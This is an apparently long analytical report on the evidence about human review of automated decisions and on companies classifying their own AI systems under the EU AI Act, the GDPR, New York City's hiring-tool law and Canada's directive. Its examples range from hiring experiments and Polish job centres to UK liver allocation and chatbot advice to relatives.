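Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people followed recommendations much more closely. They recruited 575 people in the United States online and analysed 1,526 hiring choices made by the 528 who provided usable data. The choices covered 16 occupations. For each one, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

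Participants could not choose equal numbers of white and non-white candidates. For well-paid jobs, they chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time when they had no recommendations. This rose to 75% when a simulated AI moderately favoured white candidates, and to 90% when it recommended only white candidates. When it recommended only non-white candidates, the figure fell to 9%. The recommendations also influenced participants who thought them poor, and previous experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

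The design made it easy to go along with the AI, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants could use its recommendation to break the tie without sacrificing quality. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch an obvious mistake. They may well be better at that than at noticing bias, which is nearly invisible in a single case. If a shortlist favours two white candidates over two equally good Black ones, someone would have to compare it with many other shortlists to see a bias.

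Nobody can tell from these two experiments why the Europeans were so much harder to sway. Possible reasons are that they were professionals, had money at stake, knew about the possible bias, and had applicants who differed in more ways.

### Recruiters who improved on the list

Review worked better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a program has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they may use or ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 of them and went straight to their own search for the rest.

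The table compares a woman's chance of selection with a man's. At 100%, women and men in the database would be equally likely to be selected.

| Group of candidates | Woman's chance as a share of a man's |
|---|---|
| Top of the program's list, for vacancies where recruiters checked it | 71% |
| Those whom recruiters contacted from the list | 79% |
| Those whom recruiters then found by searching | 88% |
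| Everyone contacted after a recruiter checked the list | 85% |
| Everyone contacted when the recruiter skipped the list | 81% |

Recruiters who went through the list contacted a more balanced group than the program had put at the top. The balance improved most afterwards, when they searched for candidates themselves. Participants in both experiments could not do this and had to choose among the candidates on the screen. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, who looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and are responsible for the final selection.

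Comparing vacancies where recruiters checked the list with those where they skipped it gives weaker evidence than comparing the program's list with what recruiters did with it. Recruiters decided when to skip, partly according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. Jobindex also does not know whom the employers hired. A more balanced list is good for women as a group, but it does not prove that recruiters found the best candidates.

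### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. The program added up points for 24 answers about each person, such as age, education and willingness to move. A clerk entered most of the answers during an interview and had the final say on the category, but had to give a reason only when changing the one the program assigned.

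*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that clerks changed the category the computer assigned to an unemployed person in fewer than 4% of cases. Many clerks were rubber-stamping the result. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the category to suit the unemployed person's expectations.

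The 4% figure could understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who wanted a particular result could sometimes choose answers that would produce it, and she would then be counted as agreeing with the program. The figure could also overstate how much good the review did, since a changed category may be worse than the original. The rate at which reviewers disagree with a program is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of who decided.

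Clerks also had no control over the most important value choice, which was how many people to put in each category. In an internal report, the ministry aimed to put about 60% of unemployed people in the middle category and 20% in each of the others, partly for economic reasons, and it set the program's scoring to produce roughly that split. People in the third category had no right to the regular employment programmes, though a clerk could move an individual out of it.

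Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government later withdrew it. The tribunal objected that the ministry had specified the personal data in a regulation when the constitution required a statute. Its ruling did not depend on the quality of the clerks' review.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. He argues that most evidence shows people cannot do the job these policies give them, and that governments then use the promise of oversight to justify tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon.

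His main court example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their own discretion. It required the scores to come with a list of warnings about the program. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

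Green finds this reasoning incoherent. If a score may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, there is no point in having it. If it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, so the court needed to ask whether the program was accurate and fair enough to do that. The court avoided that question by relying on the judge's discretion.

Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This complicates matters for regulators who regard constant agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. Frequent disagreement shows that reviewers have some influence, but they may be using it to add their own bias.

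Green also objects that the caseworker who signs a decision looks responsible when it goes wrong, even though the agency's leaders chose the program. He would make an agency justify its need for the program in writing and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the program.

The best argument for human review is that approving a program in advance cannot replace having a person look at each case. Suppose a benefits agency tests a program on 10,000 past claims, finds it accurate and wins public approval. The program will still wrongly refuse a woman whose employer reported her wages twice. A caseworker who opens her file can correct the error, even if the caseworker is no better than the program at making predictions.

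The evidence is also less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening program's errors. The Danish results appeared after he wrote. Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to show that it works.

His argument is strongest where a reviewer's presence removes other protections, as it does under Article 22 and California's regulations. It is weaker where a law also requires someone to test the program, because the reviewer is then not the only safeguard.

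### Authority, information and time

Regulators have tried to describe what a reviewer needs to influence a decision. The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines call for authority and competence, and California also requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the reviewer's time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, sets a higher standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a conscientious reviewer who does not improve the decisions is not providing meaningful oversight. The paper is not a legal interpretation, and a company could hardly know in advance whether its oversight would meet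 this standard.

A reviewer without the authority to change a decision is useless as a safeguard. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used a formula that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the formula was applied. Authority alone is not enough, though. Participants in both hiring experiments were free to choose anyone, and the programs still swayed them. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so a reviewer may also be reluctant to use her authority.

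The generic programs influenced the European professionals even though they knew whether their program could discriminate and saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Green cites studies in which explanations failed to help people use predictions well, and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Expertise doesn't solve the problem either. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

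All the American participants had four minutes, so the experiment did not test whether ten minutes would have changed the results. At Jobindex, the balance between women and men generally improved as recruiters went from glancing at candidates to contacting them. This is consistent with the idea that careful attention helps, but Kaya and Bogers did not assign recruiters different amounts of time.

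None of these studies varied authority or time while keeping everything else the same. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) compares different arrangements of decision-makers, but it measures how fair those arrangements seem to the people affected, not whether they improve decisions. Regulators' criteria are sensible minimum conditions, but there is little evidence that a reviewer who meets them all will catch a program's mistakes.

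### Why Article 14 is a duty and not a way out

Under the AI Act, a hiring program is high-risk because of its intended purpose, whether or not a recruiter checks its results. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and requires the developer to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

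An employer that appoints a good reviewer has met one duty and still has to meet the others. This makes sense because the reviewer depends on those other duties. She cannot allow for a program's tendency to underrate people who changed careers unless somebody has tested for it and told her. If her presence took the program out of the high-risk tier, the developer would no longer have to do that testing.

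Baum and Laux point out another difference from Article 22. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person within the decision process, like the gate, while Article 14 requires someone who can correct the process from outside and is genuinely prepared to do so. The same recruiter may have both roles. This is a problem if she formed her opinion of a candidate while looking at the program's score, because she is then supposed to independently check a judgement she partly took from the program.

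Outside correction need not happen case by case. A manager at our invented lender could review all 300 refusals each month, estimate how many good borrowers the lender was losing, and lower the cut-off. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement too, although it comes too late for the people already refused. Of the kinds of review described so far, only this one can change the value choice built into the cut-off.

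Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no required rate of caught errors. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation. Knowing about over-reliance may not prevent it either, since warning the European professionals about discrimination made little difference.

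### From the laboratory to the office

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The American participants spent about 25 minutes on their task, never met a candidate and never had to justify a choice to a manager. Someone who has used the same program every day for three years may have learned where it makes mistakes, or may no longer check for them.

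Reviewers can do better or worse in an office than in experiments. A caseworker can ring a claimant and ask for a missing document, which participants in the experiments could not do. She may also have 40 other files to finish that day, or fear that her manager will blame her if she wrongly overrides the program. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all affect how well staff can oversee a program. Online experiments leave out most of these factors.

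Feedback is often missing in both settings. The European professionals complained that they never learned whether they or the program had been right. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repays, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a loan officer can be too strict for years without seeing any evidence of it.

Field data has the opposite weakness. It comes from real decisions, but usually nobody knows what the same staff would have decided without the program. An office could find out by hiding the program's recommendation in some cases chosen at random. Suppose our lender's program recommends refusing 200 applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, and loan officers see that recommendation for only half of them. If the officers approve 32 of the 100 applicants whose recommendation is hidden and 30 of the others, the recommendation makes little difference.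 If they approve 32 and 5, seeing it probably led them to refuse about 27 people they would otherwise have approved. Over several thousand applications, the lender could also check whether more than 80% of the people approved without a recommendation repaid their loans. If so, the officers had noticed something that the program's estimate didn't reflect.

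## What happens when companies classify their own systems

An applicant gets a human reviewer, an explanation or a bias audit only if somebody concludes that the law applies. Most of these laws leave that judgment to the company that sells or uses the program. In New York, an employer decides whether a tool's score outweighs the employer's other criteria, and in Germany, a lender decides whether its refusals are solely automated. Driverless cars in Europe are an exception because they need type approval from a public authority.

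### Why let the company judge first?

A company can classify its own system quickly, and there are too many systems for officials to classify. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German startups. If an official needed two working days to classify each use, the work would take about 22 officials a full year and would cover only startups in one country.

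The developer also knows the system best. An official trying to find out whether a program ranks job applicants or only files their CVs would have to start by asking the developer. A company that classifies its product early can change the design while that is still easy, which is why the institute recommends classifying it during product planning.

The main objection to self-classification is that the company has an interest in answering no. The institute quotes a 2021 estimate, made for the European Commission, that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one product comply with the AI Act. The Act was still a proposal then, so the actual cost may differ, but a firm would avoid spending that much if it honestly could.

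The two mistakes also harm different people. A developer that wrongly classifies its program as covered by the law pays for unnecessary tests. If it wrongly classifies the program as exempt, it saves that money, but the people the program evaluates lose the law's protection. In doubtful cases, the law lets the developer decide which mistake is worse, even though it gains from one of them.

Some companies wrongly treat their systems as covered by the law. *Null Compliance*, the study of New York employers discussed below, notes that cautious firms may follow rules that do not apply to them, and that auditors have a reason to sell audits to firms that don't need them.

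### Claiming the filter under the AI Act

To use the AI Act's exemption for minor or preparatory work, a provider must write down its assessment and register itself and the system in an EU database before selling the system. Nobody has to approve the assessment, though a national authority may ask to see it.

Under Article 80, the authority evaluates a system against the filter's conditions if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider was wrong to classify the system as not high-risk. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to comply by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

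A provider that made an honest mistake gets a chance to correct it before any fine. This is fair to a small firm that misread a difficult text. But a firm that misclassifies its system will usually only have to do later what it should have done at the start, and an authority will find it hard to prove that the mistake was deliberate.

The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger companies. A firm with 50 employees and a turnover of €5 million therefore can't be fined more than €150,000, which is less than the lowest estimate of what compliance would have cost it in the first year. A better deterrent is probably that an authority can take a system off the market if the provider doesn't fix it.

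Authorities need some reason to look at a system. Under the amendment, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the market authority, which can request them from the provider. A body that receives several complaints about one hiring program could obtain the assessment this way.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot made by the model's developer. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and fine a provider for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. If a national authority asks it to examine a suspected breach, it has up to four months to say whether it will act.

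All of this is untested, because no provider has to claim the filter until December 2027.

### What a provider now has to register

The amendment kept the register but shortened the entries. The provider still has to give its name and contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, the filter condition it relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. It no longer has to summarise its grounds for the classification or list the countries where the system is available.

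The European Parliament and Council say that registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but that its requirements should be more proportionate. Dropping the short summary saves providers little work, because they must still write the full assessment and could copy the summary from it. Outsiders lose more. A journalist who looks up a recruitment program will learn that its developer calls it a "narrow procedural task", but not why, and only an authority can ask for the reasons.

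Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section. The entry for the program that sorts visa files would be there, although visa applicants are among the people least able to find out how an office handles their documents.

The register also covers only some of the developers that decide their systems aren't high-risk. A developer that claims the filter admits that its system has a listed use and must register it. A developer that decides its system has no listed use, or isn't AI under the Act's definition, has nothing to register. Suppose three firms sell similar programs for sorting job applications. One classifies its program as high-risk, the second claims the filter, and the third describes its program as office software. An authority browsing the database would find the first two programs but not the third, which it most needs to check.

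### 391 employers and 18 audits

Since New York City's law on hiring tools took effect in July 2023, employers have decided for themselves whether the law covers their tools. If a tool meets the law's test, the employer must publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits and notices in October and November 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

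| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of these employers were breaking the law, but the figures do not show this. An employer with no published audit may:

- use no automated hiring tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
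- have decided that its tool is outside the law;
- be waiting for an auditor;
- have an audit and be withholding it;
- have sent its notices by email or post; or
- have published the documents where the students did not find them.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these employers comply with the law and which do not. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not how many were required to, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it.

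The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere, an effect of the law that a count of published audits would miss. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. A few had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt an employer from the law.

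The published audits were suspiciously favourable. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios were that low. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and not published it.

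An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a low one is legal, but a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination case. The city could fine an employer up to $547,500 a year for not publishing, and a lawsuit could cost more. Before the study began, one employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

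The employers in the sample mostly hire Cornell graduates, so the study may not represent shops or warehouses. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public audit under the law and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. That is more than the Cornell students found but still few for a city the size of New York, and the total to compare it with is again unknown.

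Even a published audit can hide a difference in how often a tool selects men and women. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 40 men and 20 women for the first, and 20 men and 40 women for the second. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job, well below 0.8. If the auditor combines the two jobs, the totals are 60 men and 60 women, and the ratio is 1.

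### The state audits the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some of which concerned the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they used.

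The department mostly waited for complaints, which people had trouble filing. State auditors called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, and the hotline misdirected 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

In testimony on a city council bill, DCWP said that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". The small number is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants can complain only if they know that a tool scored them. An employer that wrongly thinks the law does not apply will not have told them.

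The state's audit has a similar limit. As Timko and Schmidt explain, the 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. These companies had accepted that the law applied to them. The 17 potential problems therefore show that some employers complied badly, but show little about employers that had decided they were exempt.

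The Cornell study found no audit for 373 employers. An inspector would have to visit some of them to learn whether they were using a tool covered by the law. If the city picked 100 of them at random and found that 30 were using one, it could estimate that about 112 of the 373 were breaking the law. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

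The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to train its staff, track complaints and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. It said its resources were limited and it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it was unlikely to see such evidence without looking for it.

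The department may since have become more willing to investigate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has brought a tougher approach, more money, more staff and a research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, fees and subscriptions, so the department may not turn to hiring tools until later.

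### Can companies find the right tier?

A company can classify its own system honestly and still get it wrong. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified more than 100 business systems using the draft texts of the AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% unclear. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where a wrong classification could do serious harm.

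The 2026 study of German startups used the final Act and left fewer cases unclassified. A language model sorted the startups' uses of AI, and legal experts reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the 628 startups, or 11%, because public descriptions lacked details or the classification depended on how customers would use the product. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had only transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

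The fall from 40% to 11% probably overstates how much clearer the law has become. The two studies looked at different systems, and the second one relied on public descriptions, which often leave out the details that make a case difficult. The second study also predates the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, and notes that its reviewers may have made mistakes.

appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that the European Commission's 2021 forecast, that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, does not hold for German startups. The comparison is looser than it looks. The Commission's forecast counted applications, while the institute counted startups and classified each by its riskiest use. The startups had about four uses each. If every use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of startups would have at least one. In practice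 a startup's products tend to resemble each other, so the share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) examines whether a company's own staff can classify its AI systems under the Act. The researchers gave 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff a web tool that led them through the Act's rules as a series of questions. They watched 11 of the employees classify a system from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants had trouble interpreting the legal definitions and working out what the Act covers, but clear explanations and practical examples helped considerably.

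Two legal experts had checked the tool's questions, and participants could look up examples or find an expert to contact. Most firms will have less help. The researchers compare the AI Act with the EU's rules on medical devices, which also sort products into risk classes but build on decades of practice. Companies may find the AI Act easier to apply once authorities have decided some cases.

DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, has asked the Commission to define several terms more clearly in its guidelines, including "material influence". A program's influence on the outcome is central to the filter, so a company that does not understand the term can hardly tell whether its system is exempt.

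### Would two assessors agree?

If two competent lawyers put the same system in different tiers, the company can choose the lawyer whose answer it prefers. Nobody appears to have published a test in which several people independently classify the same systems under the final Act. Schnitzer and colleagues watched 11 employees, but each brought their own system, so their answers cannot be compared.

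The agreement rate in such a test would need careful interpretation. If two lawyers each called a random quarter of systems high-risk, they would still agree on 62.5% of the systems on average, mostly because both would call many of the same systems low-risk. An agreement rate of 70% would therefore be poor, since it is only slightly better than chance.

Researchers have tested whether AI programs can do the classifying instead. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports that one program found 88% of the high-risk cases in a set of generated scenarios, and that 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. It had more difficulty separating the two lower tiers, which the Act defines less clearly. Each scenario had a known correct answer, whereas real disputes arise over systems that lawyers do not know how to classify, such as a program that summarises CVs and occasionally adds an opinion.

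### Answering in public

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it uses a computer program to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. The answers produce a score that places the program on one of four levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as outside review and more human involvement. The department must then publish the results.

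The department still assesses itself by filling in the questionnaire, but outsiders can read its answers and dispute them. If it states that the effects of a wrong benefits decision are easy to reverse, a claimant who lost her flat while waiting for an appeal can cite her case as evidence against that. The EU's register doesn't give outsiders comparable information about systems whose providers claim the filter, because those providers no longer have to summarise their reasons.

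Publishing assessments does not solve the problem the Cornell researchers found, because a department that decides the directive does not cover its program has no assessment to publish. Without a complete list of the programs departments use, nobody can tell from the number of published assessments how many departments comply.

New York City tries to compile a list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, which the agencies report every year. The March 2026 report listed a record number of tools, according to a city spokesperson quoted by City & State (2026). But in another report, the state Comptroller pointed out that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. The record could mean that agencies are using more tools or disclosing more of them.

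## Value-laden decisions that no threshold catches

A company can correctly conclude that it owes nothing under the law to the people its system affects. This is usually harmless because the system only does something like sorting holiday photos or correcting spelling. But some systems that fall outside the law's main duties also determine how much different people's interests count. All six cases in the table involve such a choice, and only the first clearly crosses a legal threshold. The results are for the EU's AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR unless the table names another law.

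| Case | Result | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A program ranks emergency calls | Caught | The AI Act lists systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls" |
| A formula allocates donor livers | Partly caught | It may not be an "AI system", but it is "automated processing" under data protection law |
| A chatbot advises a family on life support | Not caught, apart from a duty to disclose that it is a machine | The use is not on the list, and the chatbot makes no "decision" |
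| A feed ranks what millions of people see | Partly caught | The use is not on the list, but the Digital Services Act covers "recommender systems" |
| A driverless car chooses how much room to leave a cyclist | Partly caught | Traffic law sets a minimum gap, and general safety standards cover the rest loosely |
| A lender checks the owner who backs a company loan | Partly caught | The list covers only "natural persons", which the Commission reads narrowly, but Article 22 may apply |

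### Ranking emergency calls

Suppose an emergency number receives 1,000 calls a day, 20 of them life-threatening, and a program flags the calls that staff should answer first. If it flags 50 calls, it catches 17 of the 20. If it flags 150, it catches 19. Somebody has to choose between these settings. The looser one finds two more people whose lives are in danger, but it also puts another 98 callers without life-threatening emergencies ahead of the one person it still misses.

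Point 5(d) of Annex III covers this program. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission applies this point even to a program that only alerts staff to a possibly life-threatening call in the queue and leaves every decision about help to them. It also applies the point to an assistant that listens during the call for signs of a medical emergency.

A program that transcribes calls on bad phone lines and picks out relevant keywords is not on the list, because it does not classify the call. But the distinction is slight, because if the program recognises "chest pain" as a keyword but not "a funny feeling in my arm", the call-taker will see one caller's heart attack symptom highlighted and may overlook another's.

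The draft also exempts a program that interprets weather data before a likely wildfire and helps a fire service decide where to place its engines. Human analysts and the commander confirm the plan, so the Commission treats the program's work as preparatory. Yet the program may already have favoured a town with 5,000 houses over a village with a single road out. It would be high-risk if it clearly recommended where to send staff once a fire had started.

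Developers of high-risk systems will have to test them, and a test of the call program would produce the figures for both settings. The Act leaves the choice of setting to the developer and the emergency service.

### A formula for sharing out livers

Since 2018, the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to choose who gets many of its donor livers. The score combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National liver offering roadshow presentation*. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a computer predicts how long each patient on the national list would live with and without the liver, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The patient with the biggest difference gets the first offer.

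The calculation looks only five years ahead, which can put younger patients at a disadvantage. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for an average of 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a gain of two years. A 65-year-old would live for one year without it and 4.5 with it, a gain of 3.5, and so gets the liver. Over their whole lives, however, the younger patient might gain 25 years and the older one 11, so removing the five-year limit would put the younger patient first.

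A patient group pointed this out in 2015, before the scheme began. The developers had chosen five years because data for that period was readily available and longer follow-up was not, so a shortage of data helped determine how much a young person's later decades counted.

The size of the effect is disputed. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could never score high enough to get priority. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites NHS figures, first reported by the BBC, in which younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

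A longer wait does not by itself prove the formula unfair. Older patients on the list tend to die sooner without a transplant, and many people think the person closest to death has the strongest claim. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced. The score's treatment of cancer was a different problem. It predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, and for three years cancer patients rarely got livers through it. Better statistics could fix that prediction, as a revision in 2022 tried to do, but they could not establish whether 25 years for one person should outweigh another person's more urgent need.

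The AI Act does not apply in the UK, but an EU country could copy the formula. Its lawyers would first have to decide whether the formula was an "AI system", which the Act defines by seven elements. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some independence from people, may adapt after release, pursues an objective, infers from its input how to produce outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence its surroundings. Most software easily meets the other six, so the argument is usually about whether it infers.

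The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows rules people wrote, such as a database search for last month's customers. Statisticians derived the weights in the liver score from data on earlier patients rather than writing them by hand, a method that resembles the learning from labelled examples that the Commission counts as AI.

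But the guidelines also exclude "linear or logistic regression methods", because these do not go beyond basic data processing. Many years of established use is a sign that a method belongs in this group. The liver score uses Cox regression, a related method from 1972 that estimates how each factor changes the risk of death over time. A hospital could argue that the same reasoning excludes the score. A patient could answer that the exclusion appears under a heading about software for improving mathematical optimisation, which is not what the score does.

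Lawyers complained about such puzzles as soon as the Commission published the first version of its guidelines. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples, and ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, criticized the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The criticism is reasonable, since the guidelines count an early medical program that applies rules written by doctors as AI, but may not count a formula learned from the records of past patients.

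A hospital that replaced the regression with a neural network would certainly be using AI. If the network also predicted survival over five years, it would put young patients at the same disadvantage. The definition of AI depends on the technique, but the developers made the value choice when they decided what to predict. Narayanan and colleagues similarly argue that people judging a formula's fairness inspect the facts that go into it when they should often look first at what it predicts.

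If the formula did count as AI, it would probably fall under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential services, including health care. Data protection law may apply either way, because "automated processing" includes simple formulas. A surgeon can decline a liver for the patient at the top of the list, but nobody considers whether the patient in 40th place should have been higher. Her position looks much like that of the job applicants whose files nobody opened. A right to human intervention would let her ask a doctor to recheck her blood results, but it would not change the five-year limit.

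### A daughter asks a chatbot about life support

A man is in intensive care after a severe stroke. The doctors ask his daughter whether he would want to stay on a ventilator, and she asks a chatbot what she should do. *AI-Driven Information for Relatives of Patients with Malignant Middle Cerebral Artery Infarction* evaluates OpenAI's GPT-4o on a less delicate task, giving medical information to families in this position.

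Information will not settle her question, because two daughters with the same medical facts could reasonably choose differently. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* examines how people choose care on behalf of a patient, including patients with dementia. Respondents' answers depended on the quality of life they expected for the patient and how advanced the dementia was, but also on their own caregiving experience and personal values such as religious belief.

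The AI Act's list does not include advice of this kind. The closest entry in the European Commission's draft is a chatbot that assesses how urgently people who contact an emergency mental health service need help. That chatbot is high-risk because it sorts callers and directs the response, whereas the daughter's chatbot does not sort anyone. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either, because she and the doctors make the decision. A general chatbot could still be classed as high-risk if its developer failed to rule out listed uses such as hiring, but that reason would be unrelated to the advice it gave her.

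One could defend this result on the grounds that she is free to ignore the advice. Several recent experiments test how free people are to do so in practice.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing someone, and the other argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principles. The groups' reliance on rules differed by 0.90 standard deviations straight after the discussion and by 0.53 two weeks later. Their concern for overall results differed by 0.98 and then 0.73. These are substantial shifts, since a standard deviation measures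 how widely people ordinarily vary.

Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers. A second experiment weakens that explanation, because the shifts carried over to people's views on contentious public policies.

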